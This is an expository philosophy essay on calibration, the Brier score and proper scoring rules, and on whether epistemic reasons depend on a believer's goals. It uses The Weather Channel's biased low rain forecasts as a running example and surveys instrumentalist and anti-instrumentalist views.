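# Whether epistemic norms such as calibration give reasons only relative to a goal

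## Calibration, epistemic reasons, and what it means to depend on a goal

A believer is calibrated when its degrees of confidence match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is an epistemic norm, a standard for belief concerned with truth, evidence and knowledge rather than comfort or profit. Some philosophers think every believer has a reason to comply with epistemic norms, while others think a believer has such a reason only if complying would serve one of its goals.

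Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the forecasts of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the rain that fell at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The channel's forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but its low forecasts were not. It gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

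Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, blamed the error on the audience's reactions. In a magazine article excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), he wrote that people don't mind when a forecast of rain is followed by a nice day, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, said that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from Silver's book reproduced on the economics website Econlib, he called the bias deliberate and attributed it to the channel's economic incentives.

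Bickel and Kim suspected a more mundane cause, the channel's forecasting software. Bruce Rose told them that the meteorologists changed the verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering a probability. A computer program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new words. Since the program counted everything up to 29% as dry, it may have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same. Both explanations can be true, because people are unlikely to rush to fix a tool that errs in the direction viewers prefer.

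Suppose Silver is right, and the channel keeps its viewers by overstating small chances of rain. Its 20% forecasts are then miscalibrated. The channel may still have a reason to be calibrated, which its interest in viewers outweighs. Or it may have no such reason, because only people who want accurate forecasts have one and the channel wants something else.

Epistemic norms primarily govern belief, but a broadcast is a report, and a forecaster who says 20% may privately think 5%. A clearer case is a forecaster who has talked herself into believing the channel's figures. She really does expect rain on a fifth of such days, and she is better paid and no less happy for it. The dispute is over whether she has any reason to think otherwise.

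### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) calls a credence of 0.2 in a proposition calibrated if one fifth of the propositions like it are true.

Three forecasters each give a chance of rain for the same 100 days, 50 of which turn out rainy. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Since it rains on half of those days, A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 turn out rainy, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 turn out rainy. B is also calibrated, but B separates the wet days from the dry ones too, an ability called discrimination. Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as B does, but says 100% where B says 90% and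 0% where B says 10%. C discriminates as well as B but is overconfident, because C is certain every day and wrong on ten of them.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), averaged over the days, so lower is better. A's gap is always 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. B has a gap of 0.1 on 90 days and 0.9 on ten, which gives 0.09. C has no gap on 90 days and a gap of 1 on ten, which gives 0.10.

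Bickel and Kim use a standard decomposition of the score, in which it equals the variance of the outcomes plus calibration error minus resolution. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency of rain, so it measures how far the forecaster separates wet days from dry days.

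| Forecaster | Variance of outcomes | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B (90% or 10%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

C is miscalibrated but still far more accurate than A. Calibration error accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between B and C, but that difference is much smaller than the difference between either of them and A. Anyone who wants accuracy therefore wants calibration as one part of it, though in this example it is the smaller part.

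A forecaster can therefore also be calibrated while knowing very little, by keeping her forecasts close to the average. Bickel and Kim argue that forecasts for distant days are harder, but that the difficulty should show up as vaguer forecasts. A 30% forecast should come true 30% of the time whether it concerns the next hour or the next year. The channel's forecasts for eight days ahead, which humans rarely adjusted, were badly calibrated. They put the chance of rain at 60% on 4,082 occasions and at 50% on only 95, and their Brier score was 12% worse than that of someone who always quoted the average frequency of rain.

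Whether a credence is calibrated depends on which propositions count as "like" the one it concerns, and the definition leaves this open. Over all 100 days A is calibrated. But on the days when B says 90%, A still says 50% and it rains 90% of the time, so A is far from calibrated relative to this narrower group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the philosophers who treat calibration as a goal do not claim that there is one correct way to group propositions. They take the grouping to be part of the believer's own state of mind. Forecasters, by convention, group together all the occasions on which somebody announced the same number.

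Some philosophers go further and deny that calibration is an epistemic goal at all. In their example, someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and it lands heads only on the first toss. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss matches the frequency and is perfectly calibrated, but the first toss did land heads, so a credence of 0.993 would have been far closer to the truth. Defenders of calibration reply that credences, unlike beliefs, are meant to match frequencies, not to get close to the truth. The objection succeeds against anyone who takes calibration to be the whole of epistemic success, as forecaster A already shows. It is much weaker against the claim that calibration is one component of accuracy, as it is in the Brier score.

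### Why honesty minimises the Brier score

Suppose the true chance of rain is *p* and a forecaster reports *r*. With probability *p* it rains and the loss is (1 − *r*)². With probability 1 − *p* it stays dry and the loss is *r*². The expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The other term is a penalty that is zero only when *r* = *p*. When the chance of rain is 90%, the expected loss is 0.09 for B's report and 0.10 for C's. When the chance is 5.5% and the channel says 20%, the expected loss is about 0.073, some 40% more than the 0.052 expected from reporting 5.5%.

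A forecaster doesn't know the true chance and has only her credence. But the same algebra holds with her credence in place of *p*, so she expects to score best by reporting it exactly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the probability distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery say that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

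Many natural-looking rules fail the test. One is to score the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Where the chance of rain is 90%, a forecast of *r* then has an expected loss of 0.9 − 0.8*r*, which keeps falling until *r* reaches 1. On the same 100 days B would average 0.18 and C 0.10, and B could improve only by pretending to be sure. The logarithmic score, by contrast, is proper, and it penalises false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, A averages 0.69 and B 0.33, while C's loss becomes infinite on the first day that C is certain and wrong. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open evaluates entrants by the Brier score, and its counterpart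 Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The algebra shows that if a forecaster wants a low expected Brier score, she should report her credence. It doesn't show whether she has any reason to want a low score, and a channel that depends on viewers for its income might prefer to judge forecasts by how many complaints they draw.

### Reasons that depend on a goal

Kiesewetter, in *Are epistemic reasons normative?*, distinguishes explanatory, motivating and normative reasons. An explanatory reason explains why something happened, as ice on the road explains why a car skidded. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act. For example, somebody may leave early because she expects traffic, whether or not leaving is a good idea. A dispute about what anyone has reason to believe concerns normative reasons, which *Epistemic Reasons I* describes as considerations that count in favour of acts and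 attitudes.

An epistemic reason is a consideration that bears on whether a proposition is true and so counts for or against believing it. Evidence is the standard example. A forecast of rain is an epistemic reason to believe that it will rain, although, as Kiesewetter notes, it does not explain why it will rain. The fact that viewers like forecasts that overstate the chance of rain is not an epistemic reason to believe that it will rain, because it has no bearing on the weather. Kiesewetter defends the usual view that epistemic reasons are fully normative, as moral and prudential reasons are. He also lists a growing number of philosophers who doubt this and hold that evidence can make a belief correct without giving anyone a genuine reason to hold it.

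A hypothetical reason is one that a person has only because she has a certain goal. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher who denies that reasons for belief work this way, gives the example of someone in an audience who has a reason to raise her hand because she wants to ask a question. If she stops wanting to ask it, then, other things being equal, she no longer has that reason. A categorical reason is one that a person has whatever her goals are. The usual examples are moral. On the common view, if somebody has a right, everybody else has a reason to respect it, including those who would rather not.

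"Goal" has a wide sense here. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, the philosopher Philippa Foot counts long-term projects and devotion to a family or a cause among the wants on which a hypothetical "should" can rest. She remarks that someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even on a morning when the thought of being one leaves them cold. A hypothetical reason therefore need not be selfish or fickle.

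Foot also shows that "whatever one's goals" can mean two different things. A rule can apply to people whatever their goals, or it can give them a reason to act whatever their goals. If you advise a traveller to take a certain train and then learn that he is not going home after all, you have to withdraw the advice. But a club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say "Sorry, I was mistaken" on learning that the man is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club. The rule still applies to him, yet he may see no reason to obey it, and Foot thinks he might be right. Rules of etiquette likewise apply to people who find them silly, but they have, in her phrase, no "automatic reason-giving force".

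Foot's suggestion that moral rules are no better placed than etiquette remains contested, but one can use the distinction without accepting it. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* distinguishes between a norm applying to someone and a norm binding her, and illustrates the difference with a blackjack player. He holds 11, the dealer shows a 6, and he doubles his bet, which is what a player trying to maximise his winnings ought to do. But he is secretly trying to lose. It still makes sense to say that he made a good bet, even though he had no reason to make it.

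Forecaster C is overconfident in the same way that the blackjack bet is good. We can establish this by comparing C's forecasts with the record, without asking what C wanted. Whether C has a reason to be less confident is a separate question about what philosophers call the authority of the norm, meaning its power to give someone a real reason to comply.

### Two claims under the name of instrumentalism

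Epistemic instrumentalism is the family of views that explain epistemic norms in terms of means and ends. In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard argues that the name covers two claims, which both supporters and critics tend to conflate.

Norm-instrumentalism is a view about what epistemic norms require. It holds that being epistemically rational is simply taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The norm applies only to people who have those ends, much as a law for adults doesn't apply to a child. On this view, a calibration norm doesn't apply to a forecaster who does not care whether her credences fit the facts, so she is not epistemically irrational even if they don't match the record.

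The other claim, source-instrumentalism, is about where the norms get their authority. It holds that people have reason to conform to epistemic norms because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to their ends. These ends can be of any sort, such as making money, gaining a reputation or staying dry. A source-instrumentalist can agree that the indifferent forecaster violates a norm that applies to her, but hold that she has no reason to conform to it unless being calibrated would get her something she wants.

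Côté-Bouchard explains why neither claim implies the other by a comparison with divine command theory in ethics. Someone might think that God's commands determine the content of moral rules, but that people have reason to obey those rules because obedience makes human lives go well. Someone else might think that morality requires people to maximise happiness, but that its authority comes from God, whose command gives them reason to do so.

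The same combinations are possible in epistemology. One can hold that epistemic rationality consists in taking the means to true belief, and that people have reason to take those means because true belief is good in itself, or because their having that reason is a basic fact. Côté-Bouchard attributes roughly this kind of view to the philosopher David Papineau, on which epistemic norms are requirements to pursue truth but get their authority from several sources, including moral and prudential value. Or one can hold that the norms are duties that don't refer to anyone's goals (follow the evidence, avoid incoherence, let confidence match frequency), and that people have reason to follow them only because doing so helps them get something they want. A scientist who wants recognition would have such a reason.

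The distinction matters for assessing objections. Suppose a person has no interest in some question, but her belief about it is plainly unjustified. This is a problem for norm-instrumentalism, which implies that no epistemic norm applies to her. It is not a problem for source-instrumentalism, which is compatible with her belief being unjustified. An objection to source-instrumentalism would have to show that she has a genuine reason to change her mind even though doing so would serve none of her ends, epistemic or otherwise. The intuition that her belief is unjustified is firm, but the intuition that she has such a reason is much less so. Whether calibration gives reasons only relative to a goal is a question about authority, so source-instrumentalism is the view on which the answer is yes.

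### Explanation, correctness and reasons

We can ask three separate questions about a forecaster: why she is or isn't calibrated, whether it is correct for her to be calibrated, and whether she has a reason to be. They are easy to confuse in ordinary speech, because "the reason she is calibrated" can refer to what caused her calibration or to what counts in favour of it.

Explaining the channel's low forecasts requires looking at both its software and its incentives, and Silver looked for the explanation in a different place from Bickel and Kim. To find out whether the forecasts were calibrated, Bickel and Kim needed only the forecasts and the rain records. Forecasts and rain records can't settle whether the channel had a reason to do better. That question requires a view about where epistemic norms get their authority and, if the view is instrumentalist, some facts about what the channel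 wanted.

The answers can also vary independently. If an editor quietly corrected a forecaster's figures every evening, her published forecasts would be calibrated, but not because of her reasons. C may have every reason to be calibrated, on any theory, and still fail to be. Or suppose B learned to forecast at a station that paid its staff by their Brier scores. The pay explains B's calibration, but it does not follow that the pay is B's only reason to be calibrated, or that the reason lapsed when B left the station. Similarly, a child who learned to keep promises for fear of punishment may have other reasons to keep them as an adult. When researchers trace a language model's calibration to its training objective, they likewise explain why it is calibrated without settling what reason, if any, it has to be.

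The gap does not favour either side. Overconfidence is incorrect for everyone, but that doesn't establish that the reason to be calibrated is categorical, since breaches of etiquette are incorrect for everyone too. A philosopher who thinks the reason is hypothetical still has to show that the forecaster's goals create it, rather than merely leading her to comply.

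## The view that epistemic reasons depend on the believer's goals

Instrumentalists hold that a forecaster should match her confidence to the facts because doing so helps her achieve her goals, just as a cyclist should pump up her tyres because it helps her get where she wants to go. They disagree about whose goals create the reason and about whether anyone lacks those goals.

### Epistemology as engineering

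The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 that epistemology should become "a chapter of psychology" and study how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. Many readers thought he was abandoning the question of which beliefs are justified, since psychologists only describe how people form them. Quine rejected that reading in a 1986 reply to Morton White, where he described normative epistemology as "a branch of engineering" and "the technology of truth-seeking". He wrote, "There is no question here of ultimate value, as in morals". An engineer who knows what a bridge is for can work out from physics and geology how to build it. Likewise, Quine thought, once someone has said she wants truth or accurate predictions, how she should form her beliefs is a factual matter.

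Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, gives an example from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow in the brain, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about information processing, which neurons do with electrical signals. In 2001 a team measured both at once and found that blood flow correlated with the signals entering a brain area and the processing inside it, but not with the signals leaving it. So a researcher who wants to know which areas are sending output should not rely on these scans. This advice about what to believe follows from a measurement and a goal. The algebra of the Brier score similarly supports the advice to report your real credence if you want a low expected score.

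Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, thought that every rule of scientific method is conditional on a goal, even when scientists leave the goal unstated. Karl Popper, for example, told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, meaning those added only to rescue a theory. Laudan read this as advice to avoid such hypotheses if you want very risky theories, and he thought experience could show whether the advice works. Gerald Doppelt objected that some basic standards of science are unconditional, and Resnik (1992) proposed dropping the distinction between conditional and unconditional rules. Schmaus (1996) argued that Laudan's rules have normative force only if scientists' epistemic goals serve practical concerns.

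Richard Foley defined the epistemic goal as "now believing truths and now not believing falsehoods". On his theory, a belief is epistemically rational for a person if, on careful enough reflection, she would think that holding it was an effective way to achieve this goal. Because of the word "now", a belief's later benefits don't count. Suppose a student who wrongly thinks she is gifted at mathematics works harder and ends up knowing far more of it. Her false belief would serve the goal of having many true beliefs over her lifetime, but it doesn't help her believe truths now. A version of the theory for credences would need a similar goal, such as now having credences that are as close as possible to the truth.

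Foley suggested that perhaps nobody can lack the epistemic goal, in a broad enough sense of "goal", because "the vast majority of us are intrinsically curious about the world". But this leaves out some people, and even someone who is curious about the world can be completely indifferent to particular questions, such as what the weather will be in Omaha tomorrow.

### The naturalist motive

Much of the appeal of instrumentalism comes from naturalism, the view that the world contains only the kinds of things science can study. In *Naturalism and Rationality*, Hookway describes the hope that all the important normative questions in epistemology are about how means relate to ends, and that empirical information can settle them. A philosopher who thinks that evidence gives people reasons regardless of what they want has to explain what kind of fact this is and how anyone came to know it. An instrumentalist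 seems to need only two ordinary facts, that a person wants something and that a certain way of forming beliefs would help her get it.

Quine showed that naturalists can offer advice conditional on a goal, but Wrenn objects that he also seems to have assumed that epistemology needs no other kind. Quine's only apparent ground was that naturalists can't supply any other kind. Causal knowledge also doesn't show that a goal is worth having. Wrenn compares advice on getting the most out of one's dinner with advice on getting the most out of one's heroin. Sharing it with friends may be an equally effective way to achieve either goal, but only one of the goals seems worth pursuing.

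The causal part of the instrumentalist's account is easy to understand, but it is also less clear how a desire creates a reason. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The urge alone hardly seems to give him a reason to do so. Perhaps reasons come from what people desire, such as pleasure or achievement, and not from the desire itself. McGrath thinks an instrumentalist could adapt by saying that everyone has reason to have some set of aims, and hence reason to believe what would help achieve them. But the instrumentalist would then have to explain the reason to have those aims, and it couldn't come from a desire.

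### An argument from having any goals at all

Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, accepts Quine's approach but asks why truth should be the goal. Kornblith argues that the meaning of the word "justified" can't settle this. Stephen Stich had imagined a culture whose words for good belief embody different standards, and we have no reason to prefer our standards just because English words embody them. Philosophers can't stipulate the goal either, because then those who favour truth and those who favour biological fitness would only be choosing different standards, not disagreeing. There is also unlikely to be a particular goal that every human being shares, since people are "a very diverse lot; some of us are quite strange". Kornblith therefore tries to derive epistemic norms from having any goals at all.

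He develops the argument against Stich, who wanted people to judge their ways of forming beliefs by how well these promote whatever they value for its own sake, such as health, happiness or their children's welfare. Suppose someone who cares only about happiness takes this advice and comes to form whatever beliefs make her happiest. When she has to choose between two toasters, her beliefs about how each one works, how much she values toast, and which purchase is better will be the ones that make her happiest, so she won't find out which toaster would actually make her happier.

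The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Everyone values something.
2. Anyone who values something has to choose between courses of action by estimating their consequences and weighing them.
3. The weighing serves her values only if the beliefs that go into it are largely accurate.
4. So everyone has a practical reason to want a mind that reliably arrives at truths, and to judge ways of forming beliefs by that standard.

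In a note, Kornblith adds that "accurate probabilities" would do in place of truths, so his argument also covers calibration. Suppose a cheap toaster costs $30, a sturdy one that never fails costs $40, and a breakdown would cost the buyer another $60. If the cheap one has a 5% chance of breaking down, its expected cost is $33 and it is the better buy. A buyer who puts the chance at 20% expects it to cost $42, so she buys the sturdy one and pays $7 more than the cheap one's actual expected cost.

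Kornblith calls the resulting instruction to seek the truth "hypothetical, even if universal", because it depends on having goals, but everyone has some. He says he is not hostile to a categorical account, but can't see how to give it any substance.

### Testing the steps

Everyone we are likely to meet values something. But Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, imagines a brain that forms by chance in empty space, with no body and no human goals. Willoughby is inclined to think that no norm has any force for such a brain. An instrumentalist can accept this and take "universal" to mean applying to everyone who has goals.

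The claim about weighing is also safe if it concerns a person's life as a whole, but it doesn't imply that she weighs anything in connection with every belief she has. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, mention someone who decides, without any evidence, that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass. He has plainly made an epistemic mistake, but it is hard to find a practical decision, such as what to buy or where to go on holiday, that will go wrong as a result.

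The claim that weighing requires accuracy is the most open to objection. To make the toaster case work, Kornblith assumes that a mind designed to serve a person's values would have mostly false beliefs. McGrath thinks a follower of Stich should deny this. False beliefs about oncoming cars and steep drops are bad for almost any goal, so such a mind would be right about them. It might be wrong only where error benefits its owner, for example by flattering her or agreeing with her community's leaders about politics, and she would still buy the right toaster.

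The argument therefore shows that everyone has some reason to want an accurate mind, but not that this reason outweighs their reason to want a mind with a few useful errors. McGrath compares it to convincing Glaucon, the sceptic about morality in Plato's *Republic*, that being moral has real advantages. Glaucon may agree and still think that being immoral has bigger ones. Which reason is stronger depends largely on whether people can be accurate where it matters and inaccurate where it doesn't, which is an empirical question. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because a person has to estimate the stakes accurately to know where an error is harmless, and the error may affect her estimate. Kornblith similarly argues that someone who has given up on truth can no longer tell whether her new way of forming beliefs is serving her well.

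Even if the conclusion is true, it concerns a general way of forming beliefs, and the reason may not carry over to each belief. McGrath illustrates this with seat belts. When he moves his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside, he has a reason to wear one, because always wearing one is a good policy. But the reason is so weak that a little discomfort could outweigh it. On the motorway he has a strong reason that doesn't depend on the policy. Evidence seems to give reasons like the one on the motorway. If he thinks his cat is outside and his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, he has a very strong reason to change his mind, and that reason is about the cat. It would be odd for him to cite the benefits of generally believing the truth.

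I find this persuasive for beliefs about cats, but less so for calibration.

A credence is calibrated only in relation to a group of similar credences, so a reason to be calibrated is a reason to have a certain policy for forming them. A forecaster asked why she thinks rain is unlikely tomorrow will talk about the sky, but if asked why her 20% forecasts should come true a fifth of the time, she would naturally mention the benefits of being a calibrated forecaster. However, those benefits come from accuracy as a whole. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

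### Embedded goals

Willoughby thinks instrumentalists have made trouble for themselves by looking for one goal, or one mechanism, that gives everyone a reason in every case. He lists several ways in which conforming to epistemic norms is useful:

- Accurate beliefs help with almost anything. To get a promotion, for example, it helps to have accurate credences about whether flattering the boss will work.
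- Information that seems useless may matter later. You probably don't care what the state beverage of Delaware is, but a quiz show might one day offer a million dollars for the answer.
- Conforming when little is at stake keeps a person in practice for when much is.
- Some common goals require it, such as deserving other people's trust.
- People who deny the obvious make others uncomfortable, and few are good enough liars to hide it.
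- Many people want to help a group, such as a business or a scientific community, that is trying to find things out.

Conforming to epistemic norms also usually takes little effort, and often less than violating them. Readers believe without effort that there is a page in front of them, and would struggle to believe otherwise. Since people rarely care which way the truth turns out, even a small chance of a benefit can be enough to give them a reason to conform. It is less obvious that calibration takes little effort, because finding out how often one's 70% guesses come true requires records and patience.

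Willoughby compares epistemic norms to health to explain how so many shifting benefits could produce a steady reason. Some people pursue health for its own sake. Everybody else still has reason to look after it, because it helps with a career, a marriage or dunking a basketball. He calls health an embedded goal, meaning one whose achievement promotes many of a person's other goals. A person who doesn't feel like a walk this evening still has a health reason to take one. People can have an embedded goal without knowing about it. A child playing his first game of chess wants to win, so he has the embedded goal of castling early, though he has never heard of castling. Likewise, someone who has never heard of calibration could have it as an embedded goal.

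Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Most modern people have reason to earn money. A prehistoric toolmaker had no use for money but still needed to gather resources, so gathering resources is the more deeply embedded goal. Willoughby thinks the goal of conforming to epistemic norms is among the most deeply embedded of all. Calibration may be less deeply embedded, since a creature could need true beliefs about where the food is without needing finely graded degrees of confidence.

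On this view, some people could have no epistemic reasons at all. Critics object that such people still seem to have them. Willoughby answers that such people are so rare that treating epistemic reasons as universal is a good rule of thumb, but that philosophers have extended it too far. He also argues that his opponents must accept a suspicious coincidence, in which people learned to value conforming to epistemic norms because it is useful, and conforming then turned out to be valuable for an unrelated reason. An opponent can reply that the two are related, because evidence indicates what is true, and this may explain both why following it is useful and why it gives people reasons.

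### The quarrel over universal reasons

Many instrumentalists try to show that everyone always has a reason to conform to epistemic norms. Willoughby (2023) argues in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* that all these attempts fail.

Mark Schroeder holds that any chance of promoting a goal creates at least a slight reason. On his view, there is always some reason to follow the evidence, because true information might always be useful. But Willoughby points out that ignoring the evidence might always be useful too, and nobody thinks this gives people a standing reason to ignore it. Schroeder must therefore explain why the slight reasons to follow the evidence seem so important when the slight reasons to ignore it don't. A good explanation of that difference would account for the special standing of epistemic reasons by itself, without any appeal to slight chances of promoting a goal.

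Others argue that following the evidence as a general rule serves one's goals, even if a particular belief is useless. Willoughby replies that if following the rule in a given case does some good, for instance by preserving a habit, the rule adds nothing to the ordinary calculation of benefits. If it does no good, any reason to follow it in that case is not instrumental. Hannon and Woodard compare following the rule when it does no good to following a map because it is usually reliable, even though you have good grounds to think it will lead you astray this time.

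A goal that everybody shares would avoid these problems. Ernest Sosa finds it plausible that, other things equal, people would prefer any given belief of theirs to be true. Willoughby replies that they would equally prefer to win any given game of chess, yet reasons to win at chess don't seem inescapable. Besides, some people are probably indifferent to truth. Côté-Bouchard proposes instead that agents necessarily want to act for genuine reasons, which requires them to follow the evidence as a rule. Willoughby thinks that if people really had this goal, they would talk about it as they talk about health and money. This objection is weak because people seldom mention what they take for granted. His stronger objection is that the proposal still relies on a rule and so faces the same dilemma.

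His general argument is that no tool is useful in every situation (a knife doesn't help anyone meditate), and that it would be astonishing if epistemic norms were the exception. He asks us to imagine a man who cares about very little, and an all-powerful god who ensures that the man's beliefs have no effect on whether his goals are met. That man gains nothing from accuracy. The example is far-fetched, but it refutes the claim that conforming to epistemic norms is useful in every possible case. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that everybody alive has some use for an accurate mind, which is most of what Kornblith needs.

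### The goals of a community

Individual goals vary, so some instrumentalists look to the goals of groups. Michelle Dyke (2021) argues that epistemic reasons are instrumental but depend on aims "attributable directly to epistemic communities" (quoted in Hannon and Woodard). A forecaster would then have a reason to be calibrated because calibration serves her community's aims, even if she gets nothing out of it herself. In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame* (2024), Dyke argues that instrumentalists who rely on individual ends have special difficulty explaining why people sometimes deserve blame for their beliefs.

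It is unclear why the community's goal should give the individual believer a reason. Willoughby notes that a person might belong to a community with sexist aims without having any reason to advance them. If the believer shares the community's aim, she has a reason, but that reason again comes from her own goals.

Hannon and Woodard begin with the fact that nobody can find out everything they need to know alone. People therefore rely on what others tell them, which puts them at risk from those who indulge in wishful thinking or don't bother to check. A community reduces this risk by getting its members to follow the same rules for forming beliefs. Listeners can then accept a speaker's conclusion without going through all her evidence. People enforce the rules by criticising those who break them and trusting them less, and children grow up feeling that the rules simply hold. This feeling may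 make the system work better, because someone who followed the evidence only when it benefited them would be a poor source of information.

This account suits calibration. A listener who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain can use the number only if she knows roughly how often such forecasts come true. If every forecaster meant something different by 70%, she would need to learn each one's record.

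If the goal is the community's rather than the believer's, that explains why nobody can escape criticism by saying that she doesn't care about the truth. But the standard can then apply to her without giving her a reason to comply. Hannon and Woodard accept this. They say that epistemic norms apply to everyone and that a person who violates them is not believing as she ought, but they deny that she must therefore have a reason to comply. Usually she will have one, since other people's disapproval is unpleasant and their trust is useful. Where she has none, they think it may still be justified to tell her that she has, much as one might assure a nervous student that the exam will go well. Many philosophers will find an "ought" without a reason hard to accept. Another problem is that error can serve the community's aims too. A town that wants its people to evacuate promptly might do best if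 they overestimate the chance of a flood.

### A forecaster with no use for calibration

The forecaster in the earlier example has convinced herself that the channel's figures are right, and she is better paid for it. Quine and Laudan could tell her how to become better calibrated, but their advice gives her no reason to change unless she wants accuracy. On Foley's theory, she has a reason to change if she is even a little curious about whether it will rain, as most forecasters presumably are.

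Kornblith would say that the forecaster has a reason to care how accurate her beliefs are, because she uses the same mind to forecast rain and to make her other decisions. Her salary may outweigh that reason. The reason is very weak if she can confine the error to rain and none of her decisions ever depends on rain.

Willoughby would first doubt that the woman described has no use for calibration. She presumably plans picnics and wants her colleagues' respect, and she may one day apply for a job where somebody checks her record. If we stipulate that she really has no use for calibration, he would conclude that she has no epistemic reason to be calibrated, and that she is neither epistemically rational nor irrational in believing as she does.

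On Dyke's view, the forecaster would still have a reason to lower her figures, because the communities she belongs to need accurate forecasts. Hannon and Woodard would say that she ought to lower them and that her colleagues may criticise her if she doesn't, even if she has no reason to listen.

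## The view that epistemic reasons hold whatever the believer's goals

Anti-instrumentalists think that the forecaster who has talked herself into believing the channel's figures has a reason to lower them, even if accuracy would never get her anything she wants. On their view, the sky and the rain records give her that reason because they indicate that it will probably stay dry. Some philosophers call the position intrinsicalism because it treats epistemic reasons as part of the nature of belief. Much of the recent debate goes back to Thomas Kelly's 2003 paper *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*.

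### Evidence nobody asked for

Kelly begins with the fact that instrumental reasons disappear when the goal does, as in the example of raising a hand to ask a question. He then denies that people have a general goal of believing truths. He says he doesn't care at all whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He doesn't prefer a true belief about these things to no belief, or even to a false one. But if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it. He couldn't get rid of that reason by ceasing to care, as he could if epistemic reasons were instrumental, like the reason to raise a hand.

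Kelly adds that his reason would be the same if he had looked for the same evidence because he wanted to know. This is awkward even for an instrumentalist who finds some small goal that the belief would serve. Reasons that come from goals get stronger as the goals matter more, so a person with heatstroke has more reason to find a tap than someone who is slightly thirsty. But the strength of evidence doesn't depend on how much the answer matters to someone. If one person has bet her house on Russell's being left-handed and another doesn't care, a letter complaining about his smudged left-handed writing supports that conclusion equally for both. The bet gives the first person more reason to look for further evidence, but it doesn't give her more reason to be confident once she has read the letter.

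In Kelly's other example, he is about to watch a thriller when somebody nearby gives away the ending. He wanted to have no belief about how the film ends, so forming one frustrates his goal, but he now has a good reason to form it. Kelly points out that avoiding spoilers makes sense only if people can acquire reasons they don't want. If wanting not to know stopped the evidence from giving him a reason, he could listen to the whole plot and reasonably remain undecided about the ending.

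An instrumentalist can reply that people cover their ears because they expect hearing the ending to make them believe it, whether or not it gives them a reason to. People also avoid catchy tunes, which aren't reasons to believe anything. But a film lover wouldn't cover her ears if she knew the speaker was inventing the ending, so her aim is to avoid good evidence. The example shows that evidence affects what people believe whatever their goals, which supports Kelly's conclusion but doesn't prove it.

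Philosophers call the Russell example a case of epistemic indifference and the film example a case of truth-avoidance. Both examples support an argument that Côté-Bouchard named the too-few-reasons objection, because instrumentalism seems to leave people with fewer reasons than they have.

### Which goal is it?

In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip asks instrumentalists which goal gives people their epistemic reasons. It could be a general goal of believing truths, a particular goal such as finding out when the café opens, or a practical goal such as getting a coffee.

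Worsnip doubts that he has the general goal. If he did, he would have a reason to find out how many unicycles there are in Mexico City, and he has no significant reason to do that. Learning the number isn't one of his particular goals either, and the number makes no difference to his practical goals. Yet if he came across strong evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles there, he would have a strong reason to believe it.

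The case depends on the difference between a reason to look for evidence and a reason to believe what the evidence supports. An instrumentalist might explain both verdicts by what each act requires. Someone would need an air fare and several months to count the unicycles, but could believe a figure already in front of her without effort. A very weak goal of believing truths could therefore give her a reason to believe the figure without giving her enough reason to travel. But a very weak goal gives only a very weak reason, whereas the reason to believe the figure seems as strong as the evidence for it.

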